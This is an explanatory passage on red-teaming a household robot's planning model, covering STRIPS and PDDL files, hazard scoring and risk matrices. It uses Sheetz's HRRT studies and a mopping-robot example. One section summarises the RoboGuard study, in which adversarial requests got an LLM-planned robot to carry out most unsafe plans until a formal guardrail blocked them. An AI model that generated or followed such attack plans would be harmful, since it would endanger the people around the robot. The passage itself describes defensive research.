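Nobody has yet mentioned the bottle of floor cleaner, which the robot left open on the floor after pouring some into its bucket before mopping. The bottle appears on neither list because it isn't in the model. At level 4, the red human asks for the worst possible outcome, and a parent says that the child might drink the cleaner. The team adds the predicate "cleaner locked away", adds an action that makes it true, and makes it a precondition for mopping either half of the floor.

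The team finds one more gap when it asks the question about trust. The robot relies on its camera software to detect whether the kitchen is empty. The engineer explains that the software detects only people, so the robot could treat the kitchen as empty while the dog is asleep under the table. The team redefines "kitchen empty" to mean that no people or animals are present. The model's notation stays the same, but the robot needs different software to detect animals.

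The model at the end of the first round, *M*¹, has seven actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the cleaner away | None | Cleaner locked away |
| Look around | Kitchen empty | Kitchen checked |
| Call an adult | Kitchen not empty | Kitchen empty |
| Mop the far half | Gate closed; kitchen empty; kitchen checked; cleaner locked away | Far half clean; floor not dry; kitchen not checked |
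| Mop the near half | Gate closed; kitchen empty; kitchen checked; cleaner locked away | Near half clean; floor not dry; kitchen not checked |
| Wait | Floor not dry | Floor dry |
| Open the gate | Gate closed; both halves clean; floor dry | Gate open |

If the robot sees the child when it looks around, its sensors set "kitchen empty" to false, and it has to call an adult before continuing. With nobody in the way, the robot's plan grows from two steps to seven.

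The new model still has faults that a second round could find. "Call an adult" has the effect "kitchen empty", which assumes that an adult hears the call and comes. An adult who carries the child out may leave the gate open, and the model has no action for closing it. The model also omits the bucket of diluted cleaner, which the dog may drink from.

### Why nobody can read every combination

The kitchen model grew from four predicates to seven in one round, which raised the number of states from 16 to 128 and the number of state-action combinations from 32 to at most 896. Twenty predicates would give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take a person just over twelve days. Reading every state-action combination would multiply that time by the number of actions.

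One shortcut is to look at the predicates two at a time. Twenty predicates make only 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of true and false, so the list has 760 lines, which a team could get through in an afternoon.

Checking pairs misses hazards that need three conditions. In the kitchen, the child can drink the cleaner only if the bottle is within reach, its cap is off and the child is in the room. A team that wants to check every pair of these conditions with as few cases as possible could use these four:

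| Case | Bottle within reach | Cap off | Child in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the team has checked every pair. The child can't drink the cleaner in any of these cases, at least if the cap is child-resistant. The one dangerous combination, "yes" in all three columns, isn't in the table.

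Software testers have the same difficulty. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that testing all pairs is not enough, because many failures appear only when more than two conditions are true. One or two factors caused most failures in the applications NIST examined, and progressively fewer failures involved larger numbers of factors. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, NIST suggests testing all combinations of four to six factors. In several studies, this found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

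An HRRT team can't simply copy that advice. Twenty predicates taken four at a time make 4,845 groups and 77,520 combinations of true and false. A test program can handle this many because each run covers thousands at once and the program can often detect a failed run automatically. In HRRT, a person has to read a description of a situation and recognise the hazard, for example that a child could get hurt in a kitchen.

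The team can shorten the work by starting from the person it wants to protect. The child has to be in the kitchen to slip or drink anything there, so the team can set "child in the kitchen" to true and go through the other nineteen predicates in pairs. The resulting 171 pairs and 684 lines cover every combination of the child's presence with two other conditions. This shortcut misses hazards that begin before the child arrives, such as the robot leaving the bottle out, unless the team also considers how each dangerous state came about.

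No method of combining predicates would have found the bottle before someone added it to the model. Longer lists take time away from level 4, so a team with two hours for the whole session should probably leave most of the level 2 list to the software.

### How bad suggestions get into the model

Some of a blue agent's suggested changes make the model worse. Sheetz's dissertation records two examples from ChatGPT that would have looked reasonable in a list of proposed improvements.

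In one case, ChatGPT proposed allowing redundant communication only during a communications blackout. Under this rule, the robot couldn't send a second copy of an urgent message just before the blackout, and nobody could test the backup in advance. If "blackout" means that no messages get through, the rule would permit redundant communication only when it couldn't succeed. The human rejected the proposal. In the earlier trial without people, software made a similar mistake by treating useful redundancy as inefficiency.

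ChatGPT also proposed making fire and electrical hazards mutually exclusive in the model. But a damaged cable can start a fire and still carry current while the fire burns. Under this rule, a robot that detected the fire would have to conclude that there was no electrical hazard. A planner using the model might then choose to put the fire out with water, which could electrocute someone.

It isn't clear why ChatGPT made this suggestion. Safety documents often list fire and electricity under separate headings, which may have led it to treat them as mutually exclusive. Mutual exclusion also removes a quarter of all the states, since it rules out one of the four combinations of two predicates. This can look like an improvement when the list of states is too long.

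Errors of this kind are particularly hard to find later. Once a rule forbids fire and an electrical hazard from occurring together, the software at level 2 no longer lists any state that contains both. People in the next round can't find the mistake unless someone questions the rule. In the mopping example, a rule that the floor can't be both clean and wet would have removed the line that showed the child slipping.

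The blue human should therefore check most carefully the suggestions that remove possibilities or restrict when the robot may do something. To test a mutual exclusion, they only need to look for one situation in which both things are true. To test a new restriction, they can ask whether the robot might ever need the action when the rule forbids it. Both checks take a minute and need no knowledge of planning software, so a resident can do them as well as an engineer.

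Even a harmless suggestion may not belong in the model. "Make sure the kitchen is safe", for example, contains no predicate that a sensor could check and no action that the robot could take. The blue human can ask which precondition, effect or action a suggestion would change, and drop it if nobody can say.

Saving the model from every round lets a team find the round in which a bad rule entered and remove the rule without losing everything that came afterwards. Sheetz and colleagues save every version because an earlier, simpler model may solve a given problem with less computation, while a later one may contain a rare case that matters.

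### When to stop

The team stops when the factors it is still considering for the model are negligible. Sheetz and colleagues leave the team to judge when that is, and some judgement of this kind is unavoidable. They also advise repeating the analysis whenever the team changes the model and reflects on what is missing from it. Since nearly every round changes the model, a team that followed this advice exactly would never finish.

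Whether a factor is negligible depends on how severe the harm could be as well as how likely it is. The dog may be very unlikely to drink from the bucket, but a vet's advice about the cleaner would be a better reason to call the bucket negligible than the team's feeling that the dog is sensible. Members may also disagree, because an engineer who wants to finish the project and a parent who will live with the robot have different reasons to call something negligible. The rule doesn't specify whose view counts. Letting either of them demand another round would be a cautious way to settle it.

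A team can also watch for saturation, the point at which further rounds mostly repeat earlier suggestions. In one of the study's settings, this happened at about the sixth round. Repetition is easier to observe than negligibility, but it may only mean that the questioner has run out of questions. A chatbot with a fixed script will run out sooner than a curious person, and a language model may keep giving the same answers because it keeps getting the same prompts. Before stopping because of repetition, the team should try a change, such as bringing in a new person or walking through the room again. If this turns up new hazards, the earlier suggestions were repeating because of the questions.

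The study's sessions don't show how well people apply the stopping rule. Sheetz and colleagues ran five rounds in each setting for their main planning tests and ten in one setting to look for saturation, and they don't report any team ending a session by judging the remaining factors negligible. Repeating the levels also doesn't by itself solve the problem of unknown unknowns, as they acknowledge, because a team can't judge a factor such as the bucket negligible until someone has mentioned it.

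When the team stops, it should write down each factor it considered but left out, and why. Someone can later check a reason such as "We ignored the dog's water bowl because the robot mops around it." The list also helps the team decide when to meet again, because some of the reasons will no longer hold if the family moves the bowl, gets a second dog or has a baby who starts to crawl.

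## Turning the findings into a safer plan

The changes the blue human accepts protect people only once the robot's planner uses them. Sheetz and colleagues rewrote their revised models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation researchers introduced in 1998 so that different planning programs could read the same problem. They then gave the files to Pyperplan, a planner anyone can download.

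### Writing the model as a file

In PDDL, a domain file lists the predicates and actions, and a problem file gives the starting state and goal for one job. The kitchen robot could keep the same domain file for months and get a new problem file each time it mops.

In the domain file for *M*¹, the kitchen model at the end of the first round, the action of opening the gate might look like this:

```
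(:action open-gate
  :precondition (and (gate-closed) (floor-dry)
                     (far-half-clean) (near-half-clean))
  :effect (and (gate-open) (not (gate-closed))))
```

The model had one predicate for the gate, but the file has two because Pyperplan reads only STRIPS, the simplest part of PDDL. In STRIPS, a precondition or goal can require something to be true but can't require it to be false. The robot's goal includes an open gate, so the file needs a predicate for the gate being open. Likewise, the file needs "floor-wet" as well as "floor-dry" because the robot waits only when the floor is wet.

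It is easy to make a mistake with these pairs. Mopping has to make "floor-wet" true and "floor-dry" false. If the person writing the file forgets the second effect, the floor in the model is wet and dry at once, and the planner can open the gate right after mopping. The child then slips as in the original model, even though the team added a precondition to prevent it.

A STRIPS planner treats any statement missing from the problem file's starting state as false. Suppose mopping requires "kitchen-empty", and someone forgets to state whether the kitchen is empty. The planner treats "kitchen-empty" as false, so the robot doesn't mop. Some planners also accept a rule that the robot may mop unless "child-present" is true. With that rule, the same kind of omission would let the robot mop while a child is in the kitchen. A team should therefore word its safety conditions as facts that someone has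 to establish, such as "hands clear of the mug" for the tea-making robot.

### How the planner searches

STRIPS takes its name from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program written around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. Every action *a* has three lists: its preconditions, pre(*a*), the statements it makes true, add(*a*), and the statements it makes false, del(*a*). The planner can use *a* in state *s* if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and the next state is

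*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means *s* without the deleted statements and with the added ones. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

In *M*¹, the robot starts with the gate closed and the kitchen empty. The floor is dry but dirty, nobody has checked the room, and the bottle of cleaner is still out. The only two useful actions possible are locking the cleaner away and looking around. The planner works out the state after each action and continues from there. Doing both leads to the same state in either order, so the planner needs to explore that state only once. Mopping is possible once both are done, and the planner keeps searching until it reaches a state with a clean floor and an open gate.

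From this start, the robot can reach only 18 of the model's 128 states, and the shortest plan that reaches the goal has seven steps. Four plans have that length, because the robot can mop either half first and can look around before or after it locks the cleaner away. Nothing in the model makes one better than another, so the planner may return any of them.

Larger models need a shortcut, so many planners estimate how far each state is from the goal as if actions never made anything false, then explore the most promising states first. For the kitchen, the estimate is five steps, because it treats the floor as dry however much the robot mops and counts one look around for both halves. It leaves out the wait and the second look, which both protect the child. Leaving them out of the estimate does no harm as long as the estimate only guides the search and the planner still applies every precondition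 to the plan it returns.

### How a finding changes the plan

A finding can change the plan by blocking an action until some condition holds. For example, if the gate cannot open until the floor is dry, the original two-step plan is invalid and the planner must add a wait.

The team can also respond to a finding by adding a check, such as looking around before mopping. But a STRIPS planner treats the starting state as completely known, so looking around gives it no new information, and a planner that favours short plans will omit it. The team therefore has to give the check an effect that another action needs, which is why looking around makes "kitchen checked" true and mopping requires it.

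The check in *M*¹ can be out of date by the time the robot mops. In two of the four shortest plans, the robot looks around, takes the bottle to the cupboard, then starts to mop. "Kitchen checked" is still true at that point because locking the cupboard doesn't cancel it, but a child could have climbed over the gate while the robot had its back to the room. In the second round, the team can make "kitchen checked" false after any action that takes the robot's attention elsewhere, so that in every plan the robot looks around immediately before each stretch of mopping.

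Finally, a finding can add a way to recover when something goes wrong. None of the shortest plans that start with an empty kitchen include "call an adult." But if the robot has mopped the far half when its camera detects the child, the software that carries out the plan changes "kitchen empty" to false and runs the planner again from the current state. The new plan has five steps: call an adult, look around, mop the near half, wait, and open the gate.

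That plan relies on a faulty effect in *M*¹, where calling an adult empties the kitchen. The robot would probably detect the error when it looks around afterwards, but the team would do better to replace the effect with "adult called". No action in the model then removes a child, so the planner can't find a plan for the original goal while the child is there. In this situation, the robot needs a smaller goal of calling an adult and staying still. It can return to mopping once its camera shows an empty room.

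In the second round, the team also addresses the risks that an adult may leave the gate open and that the dog may drink from the bucket. It adds actions for closing the gate and emptying the bucket, and makes an empty bucket a precondition of opening the gate. It also starts the job earlier, while the cleaner is still in the cupboard, and lets the robot fetch it only when the gate is closed and the kitchen has been checked. The resulting model is *M*².

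| Version | Shortest plan |
|---|---|
| *M*⁰ | Mop the floor; open the gate |
| *M*¹ | Lock the cleaner away; look around; mop the far half; look around; mop the near half; wait until dry; open the gate |
| *M*² | Close the gate; look around; fetch the cleaner and fill the bucket; lock the cleaner away; look around; mop the far half; look around; mop the near half; empty the bucket; wait until dry; open the gate |

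The plan from *M*² takes eleven steps to do what the plan from *M*⁰ did in two. Most of the added steps take seconds, but the wait may take longer than all the others combined.

### Choosing among the saved versions

Because Sheetz and colleagues keep every version of a model, someone has to choose which one the robot plans with. In the kitchen, a simpler version might sometimes be enough. If the family is away, nobody can slip, and the plan from *M*⁰ gets the floor clean more simply. *M*⁰ also has only 16 states, while *M*², with its nine predicates, has 512. That difference would hardly affect computing time, but the difference between fifteen predicates and thirty would.

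The paper gives no rule for choosing a version. It would be dangerous for the robot's software to try the versions in order, simplest first, and use the first plan it finds. It would nearly always use *M*⁰, because a model with fewer preconditions allows more plans. Starting with the newest version and falling back on older ones has a similar fault. If the moisture sensor breaks, the robot can't establish that the floor is dry, so *M*² has no plan that opens the gate, but *M*⁰ still has one, which opens the gate even if the floor is wet.

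A failure to find a plan is therefore a poor reason to use an older version of the model. Someone could instead list the situations in which a simpler model is acceptable, such as when the house is empty, and the robot would have to confirm that it is in one of them before using that model. The robot can't use *M*⁰ to confirm that the house is empty, because *M*⁰ has no predicate for whether the family is away.

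Another option is to plan with the simple model and check the result against the newest one. Checking a finished plan is quick, because the software only has to follow its steps in order. But the two versions must use the same names. The team later split *M*⁰'s "mop the floor" action in two, so a person would first have to specify which newer actions correspond to it.

### Valid plans that are unsafe

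A planner can work correctly and still return a dangerous plan if the planning file contains a false effect. AI Captain, one of the eight settings in the study by Sheetz and colleagues, is inspired by the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and has a robot support a space mission and protect its crew. As an invented example, suppose such a robot's planning file lists deleting the air-quality hazard as an effect of checking the air quality.

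Suppose the goal is a ship without an air-quality hazard. The planner can achieve it by having the robot take a reading, because the reading removes the hazard from the model. The robot doesn't need to find the leak, run the ventilation or move anyone to another compartment, so the crew continue to breathe the same air. The plan is still formally valid, since each precondition holds and the final state contains the goal.

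This fault is easy to commit in STRIPS because the planner will never use a check that has no effect, and the most convenient effect to write is that the hazard is gone. The accurate effect is that the robot knows the air quality. A separate action, such as running the ventilation, should remove the hazard, and the robot should then measure the air again. "Call an adult" had the same fault in the kitchen, where its effect was written as an empty room even though the action only requests help.

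A file can also have the opposite problem and set conditions on an action that are too strict. Suppose that, in the same invented file, alerting the crew requires both an environmental hazard and a radiation hazard. If a solar storm raises the radiation while everything else on board is normal, the robot can't alert the crew. If the goal includes an alert, the planner reports that no plan exists. Otherwise, it may find a plan that leaves the crew uninformed, and nothing in the output shows that an alert would have been sensible.

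An engineer could easily write this while meaning that either hazard is a reason to alert the crew. But STRIPS joins preconditions with "and", so every reason listed becomes a requirement. Writing a separate alert action for each hazard would fix this. Removing the hazard preconditions altogether would be better still, because an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one.

An action that wrongly requires two hazards makes some tasks impossible, so it can lower the success rate in planning tests and attract attention. A check that wrongly removes a hazard makes tasks easier and can raise the rate. A success rate such as the 87.5% that Sheetz and colleagues report therefore doesn't by itself show whether the effects in the files are true.

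Software can find some mistakes in a PDDL file without any information about spacecraft. It can reject a misspelled predicate, list actions that the robot can never reach, and confirm that a plan is valid. But it can't detect that measuring the air doesn't change it, so for each hazard, someone has to list the actions that delete it and ask what the robot physically does to remove the hazard. If the robot only looks, reports or asks, the effect is almost certainly wrong.

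The team can also give the planner a starting state that already includes a hazard and read the plan it returns. A one-step plan for bad air would make most people suspicious, including those who can't read PDDL. The team should test hazards one at a time as well as together. If it tests the alert only with every hazard present, the alert will appear to work even if it fails when there is just one.

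### People who move and sensors that miss

Even with the effects corrected, the planning still assumes that every action works and nothing happens between steps. In *M*², the robot looks around and then mops half the floor, which assumes that the child can enter only when the robot is ready to look again. *M*² also assumes that the camera never misses the child.

The team can repair some of this within PDDL. An extension of the language gives actions a duration and supports conditions that must hold from start to finish, so the team could require the kitchen to stay empty throughout the mopping. The planner still can't keep the child out, but the software that supervises the robot can monitor this condition and stop the robot partway through if the child comes in.

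Contingent planning handles outcomes that are uncertain when the robot starts. The planner returns a tree of actions instead of a single sequence. The tree branches each time the robot looks around, with one branch for an empty kitchen and another for a kitchen with a child in it. The planner works out the next steps on both branches before the robot moves.

Preparing the branches in advance matters when a bad outcome could leave the robot stuck. In *M*¹, the robot has no action for closing a gate that an adult has left open. A robot that replans as it goes would discover this with half the floor wet and the gate open. If the model lists the open gate as a possible outcome, a contingent planner that has to reach the goal on every branch would find no plan, so the robot would never start. The engineers would then learn about the missing action before anyone could fall.

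This protection takes more computation. The *M*² plan has three looks, which give up to 2³ = 8 courses of events, and ten would give up to 1,024. When the robot can't be sure of its current state, the planner has to reason about sets of states it might be in. The 128 states of *M*¹ form 2¹²⁸ − 1 such sets, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A good planner avoids nearly all of them, but because there are so many, contingent planning can fail on models that an ordinary planner handles easily. A tree with hundreds of branches is also much harder for a parent to review than a list of eleven steps.

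Neither a list nor a tree shows how likely each outcome is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the child is in the kitchen when the robot looks around, and that the camera misses a child one time in ten but never reports one who isn't there. (These figures are invented.) If the camera shows nobody, the chance that the child is there anyway is

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 190. STRIPS treats it as zero. A robot that mopped every day under these conditions would start with an unseen child in the room nearly twice a year. A second look would reduce the chance a great deal if the camera's misses were independent, but hardly at all if the child were sitting behind the table both times.

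Probabilistic planners can work with such figures. Sheetz and colleagues mention two kinds of model that HRRT could also revise. In a Markov decision process, each action has a probability for every outcome, and the planner looks for the best average result, scored by values that people assign. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the robot also has to estimate its current state from imperfect sensors. The planner could then calculate whether a second look, perhaps from the other side of the table, is worth the time.

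*M*¹ has up to 896 combinations of state and action, and someone has to supply outcome probabilities for each possible one. Few families could say how often their child climbs over the gate. The planner also trades harm against time, so if the team sets the penalty for a fall too low, the plan with the best average result may skip the wait, which a precondition wouldn't allow. A sensible compromise for a household robot would be to keep the most serious conditions as absolute requirements and use probabilities for choices such as where to look from.

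### Formal constraints on a language model's plan

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which turns a spoken request into a series of commands such as "go to the hallway" and "inspect the door". The model may never check the preconditions that an HRRT team wrote. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safeguard that examines the plan before the robot carries it out.

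Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a description of the commands the robot can perform and a set of rules in ordinary language, such as not harming people and not entering prohibited areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard receives an updated map of the robot's surroundings. The map lists objects and places, with links that show which places the robot can travel between and which objects it can reach from each place.

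A second language model, separate from the planner, applies the rules to this map. If the map shows a person in a hallway, the model may conclude that the robot should avoid that person and keep the hallway clear. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. The model doesn't receive the user's request, which makes it harder for someone to word a request that gets it to ignore the rules.

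RoboGuard then translates the proposed plan into the same notation as the constraints. A conventional algorithm, not a language model, compares the two and produces a version of the plan that satisfies every constraint while keeping as much of the user's request as possible.

A temporal constraint can cover more than a precondition does. For the kitchen robot, the team might write

always (gate open → floor dry),

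meaning that whenever the gate is open, the floor must be dry. In *M*², the precondition "floor dry" applies only to the action "open the gate". If an engineer later adds an action that lets the dog through, the new action also opens the gate but doesn't inherit the precondition. The temporal constraint would block it on a wet floor without anyone having to remember the earlier finding.

RoboGuard can also adapt a rule to the robot's job. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a construction site, which a delivery robot should avoid but a disaster-response robot may have to enter. An HRRT team would have to anticipate both cases and write separate conditions for each. But people have reviewed the HRRT team's conditions, whereas RoboGuard generates new constraints each time, and these may take effect before anyone has read them.

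The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose planner used the language model GPT-4o. The tests focused on deliberate attempts to make the robot do harm. Without the safeguard, the robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans. With it, the rate fell below 2.5%, and performance on safe plans did not suffer. A rate just under 2.5% would still let through about one unsafe plan in forty. The 92% does not measure how often such a robot would be dangerous in ordinary use.

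Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard worked much better when its language model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints. This seems to conflict with the car-safety study by Wu and colleagues, in which models prompted to reason first more often dismissed a real safety requirement. But RoboGuard's model receives the rules and only has to apply them to a map, while the models in the car study had to judge how serious a hazard was. Language models may be more reliable at applying a safety rule than at deciding how much safety a situation needs, but two studies of such different machines aren't enough to show this.

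RoboGuard depends on its rules and map, much as a planner depends on its model. If the map doesn't include the bucket, no constraint can cover it. Even if it does, a rule against harming people is unlikely to make RoboGuard keep the dog away from the bucket, so someone would first have to think of adding pets to the rules.

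## Scoring hazards and choosing a response during the task

When someone walks in halfway through a job, even a robot with a good set of rules has to detect the person, judge how much the intrusion matters and pick a response within a second or two. Sheetz's dissertation defines hazard conditions for these situations. Each entry describes something the robot should look for while it works and how bad it would be to find it.

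### The parts of a hazard condition

A hazard condition has four parts. The middle column shows an example, with invented numbers, of the tea-making robot's entry for a hand near the kettle.

| Part | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Camera software that looks for a hand near the spout | Engineers write it, and the robot runs it during the task |
| Consequence | Someone is scalded | The team names it beforehand |
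| Severity | 60 | The team estimates it beforehand |
| Likelihood | 0.3 | The team estimates it beforehand |

Only the detector's answer is new information from the room. The robot looks up everything else. The risk of a hazard *h* is

risk(*h*) = likelihood(*h*) × severity(*h*),

which gives 0.3 × 60 = 18 for the hand. The risk of a state *s* is the highest risk among the hazards present in it, and the risk of a task *T* is the highest among the states the robot passes through:

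risk(*s*) = max risk(*h*), over the hazards *h* in *s*

risk(*T*) = max risk(*s*), over the states *s* in *T*

If there is also a wet floor with a risk of 20, the state's risk is 20 and the hand doesn't change it. The task is acceptable if risk(*T*) ≤ *θ*, where *θ* is a threshold. The threshold expresses how much risk people are willing to accept, so no measurement can determine it. The people who might get hurt should have a say in choosing it.

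To set the likelihood, the team has to decide what period it covers. Suppose the robot scalds someone once in a thousand cups and makes five cups a day. The likelihood is 0.001 for one cup, but the chance of at least one scald in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 0.84. With a severity of 60, the risk is 0.06 per cup and about 50 over a year. A team that mixes the two measures in one list can rank its hazards wrongly even if every estimate is accurate.

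### Two faults in the formulas

The dissertation also converts risk into a safety score,

safety = 1 ÷ risk,

and describes the score as lying between 0 and 1. It doesn't always. A hazard with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 0.3 has a risk of 0.6, and 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67. Every risk below 1 produces a score above 1, and a risk of zero produces no score at all, since nothing can be divided by zero.

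The score still puts hazards in the right order, so a robot that only compares two of them will choose correctly. Problems arise when software or a person relies on the score's range. A program that rejects values above 1 as errors would reject the safest states, and a display that shows the score as a percentage would show the kitchen as 167% safe. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + risk) stays in range and gives a score of 1 when the risk is zero. If 100 is the highest severity the team uses, 1 − risk ÷ 100 is easier to read. It turns risks of 10 and 80 into scores of 0.9 and 0.2, while the dissertation's formula gives 0.1 and 0.0125.

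The second fault matters more. The task's risk is that of its worst hazard, so three hazards with a risk of 30 each pass a threshold of 40 as easily as one does. Suppose each of the three has a severity of 100 and a likelihood of 0.3. If they are independent, the chance that at least one hurts somebody is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. A single hazard with a likelihood of 0.66 and a severity of 100 would have a risk of 66 and exceed the threshold.

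Adding the risks would catch this case, since three times 30 is 90. But a sum depends on how finely the team divides its list. If one danger is listed under two names, the sum counts it twice, while the maximum stays the same. A team could keep the maximum as a first test, then remove the duplicates and work out the combined chance of each serious consequence.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can also give very different hazards the same score. A 1% chance of a harm rated 100 has a risk of 1, and so does a 50% chance of a harm rated 2. Few parents would regard a small chance of a child drinking bleach as equivalent to a frequent stubbed toe. This is another reason to keep the most serious conditions as preconditions, which a low likelihood can't override.

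### What critics of risk matrices object to

Scoring by likelihood and severity is much older than HRRT, and so is criticism of it. Sheetz and colleagues cite a guide to the five-by-five risk matrix, a table whose rows and columns are bands of likelihood and severity and whose cells give a priority such as "medium" or "high". Organisations use such tables to assess risks ranging from highway construction to terrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

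*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) works through one of his examples, which compares two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as marginal or critical, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, though, the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

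Matrices can also do worse than guessing, according to the list of Cox's objections in Talbot (2018). This can happen when likelier hazards tend to be less severe, as they often are in a kitchen. A crude matrix might divide likelihood and severity into two bands each, where "high" means a likelihood above 0.5 or a severity above 50. A hazard that is low on both gets a low priority, and one that is high on only one gets a medium priority. The figures below are invented.

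| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Priority in the matrix | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops a mug near bare feet | 0.4 | 35 | Low | 14 |
| Robot splashes someone with lukewarm tea | 0.6 | 15 | Medium | 9 |
| Robot scalds someone | 0.1 | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |

The matrix ranks the mug last, although it has the highest risk of the three. The matrix therefore gets both comparisons between the mug and the others wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get one right on average.

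Sheetz's formulas avoid these errors because they multiply the numbers without first sorting them into bands, so the fuel leaks and the mug would come out in the right order. The advantage shrinks if the team picks its numbers from a short list, such as 0.1 for "unlikely" and 0.8 for "likely", because that sorts them into bands again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so the risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

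Cox also objects that nobody can rate severity objectively when the consequence is uncertain. This applies fully to the dissertation, because consequences in a robot's workspace are usually uncertain. If a moving arm hits ten people, perhaps nine get a bruise rated 5 and one gets an injury rated 100, for an average of 14.5. A team that considers the worst case will write 100, and one that considers the usual case will write 5, so the same hazard can pass or fail depending on which team rates it.

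Practitioners have defended the matrix. Talbot points out that Cox himself recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements involved, rather than abandoning the matrix. Talbot blames many of the bad results on poorly defined categories, including those in Cox's paper, and on people who used a matrix without any other information. In his account, assessors rarely analyse a risk with the matrix. They identify the risks, record the likelihood and consequences of each in a register, and only then, if at all, use the matrix to set priorities.

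Better definitions would help with the bruise and the serious injury, because the team could agree in advance whether to rate the worst case or the average. They wouldn't help with the mug, whose bands were already clear. The argument that people weigh a matrix against other information works in an office, where someone can overrule a strange ranking. A robot holding a kettle has nobody to do that, so it will consider more than the score only if someone has designed it to.

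### Same hazard, opposite responses

The dissertation's figures show why the score isn't enough. A person entering the robot's workspace is a hazard in both the household and the lunar habitat, with a severity of 100 in each. The likelihood is 0.8 in the household and 0.1 in the habitat, so the risks are 80 and 10.

Valkyrie, the household robot, slowed down while a person walked through, and iMETRO, the habitat robot, aborted its task. A rule that stopped either robot whenever a risk scored above 40 would have stopped Valkyrie but let iMETRO carry on working next to an astronaut.

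Both responses suit the way people and the robot are meant to share the space. People walk around their own houses all day, and a robot that aborted its task each time someone walked by would get nothing done. Valkyrie also had to hand someone a tool, which it can't do unless a person is within reach. iMETRO was stowing a sample, which doesn't require anyone nearby. If an astronaut appears in that confined workspace, probably neither the planner nor the astronaut intended it, and aborting loses little more than time.

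The two likelihoods also seem to measure how often people come in more than how often they get hurt, since an 80% chance of the worst possible injury would be reason enough not to run the robot. If so, they are useful before the task but misleading during it. Once the detector has found a person, the chance that someone is there is close to 1, and the relevant number is the chance of injury given that they are there.

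In an invented example, a person who enters the house has a 5% chance of injury, and a person who enters the cramped habitat has a 20% chance.

| | Household | Lunar habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before anyone enters | 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 |
| Risk once someone is there | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

The house is riskier than the habitat when the team plans the job, but less risky once someone has walked in. A team could avoid the confusion by writing down both how likely the hazard is to arise and how likely it is to cause harm if it does.

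The entry also has a single severity, whatever the robot does next. An arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so slowing down should make a collision less likely and less harmful, but the risk score stays at 80 however slowly Valkyrie moves. To compare responses by score, the team would have to estimate the remaining risk under each one and weigh it against the consequences of leaving the job unfinished.

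(The comparison isn't a clean one. The robots had different bodies, tasks and possible responses, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the setting.)

### How the robot ranks its responses

Sheetz and colleagues use separate software, which they call a risk-mitigating action-utility model, to choose the robot's response. The model gives each available action a utility, a number for how well the action suits the circumstances, and the robot performs the action with the highest utility. They trained one model for each environment on information from the HRRT sessions, which also let them try HRRT's findings in something other than a planner.

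The method behind it is logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to learn a prediction from examples. The inputs have to describe which hazards the robot has detected, since the model couldn't otherwise respond differently to a person and a dropped sample. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if hazard *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. For an action *a*, the model adds up

*z* = *bₐ* + *wₐ*₁*x*₁ + *wₐ*₂*x*₂ + …

and converts the total into a utility between 0 and 1:

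utility(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The number *bₐ* is the action's starting value, and each *w* is how much one hazard raises or lowers it. Training adjusts these numbers until the utilities fit the examples. The invented values below show how two environments can lead to opposite choices when the only hazard is a person in the workspace.

| Environment | Slow down | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| Household | *z* = −1 + 3 = 2, utility 0.88 | *z* = −3 + 2 = −1, utility 0.27 |
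| Lunar habitat | *z* = −1 + 0 = −1, utility 0.27 | *z* = −3 + 5 = 2, utility 0.88 |

The difference between the settings is in the training examples, where people have already decided which response suits each place. The calculation does not compare 80 with 10.

Sheetz weighted the training data, so some examples counted more than others. Without weights, common examples can outweigh rare ones. If slowing down is right in 95 of 100 examples and aborting is right in the other five, a model that always slows down is right 95% of the time but fails in every case where the robot should have aborted. Counting each of the five 19 times gives the two groups equal weight, so the model can no longer do well by ignoring the smaller one. However, the utilities then no longer reflect how often each response is right in practice, so a utility of 0.88 doesn't mean there is an 88% chance that slowing down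 will work.

The action with the highest utility may also be a poor one. If the candidates get 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, the robot performs the first, although the model rates none of them as suitable. To prevent this, the robot could ask for help when no action reaches a minimum utility, or choose the more cautious action when two are nearly tied. The second rule works only if the team has defined what counts as cautious at each point in the task. Stopping is dangerous while the robot is pouring, because an arm that freezes with the kettle tilted keeps pouring. The robot has to bring the kettle upright first, and it can do that only if the model's inputs include what the robot is doing as well as what it has detected.

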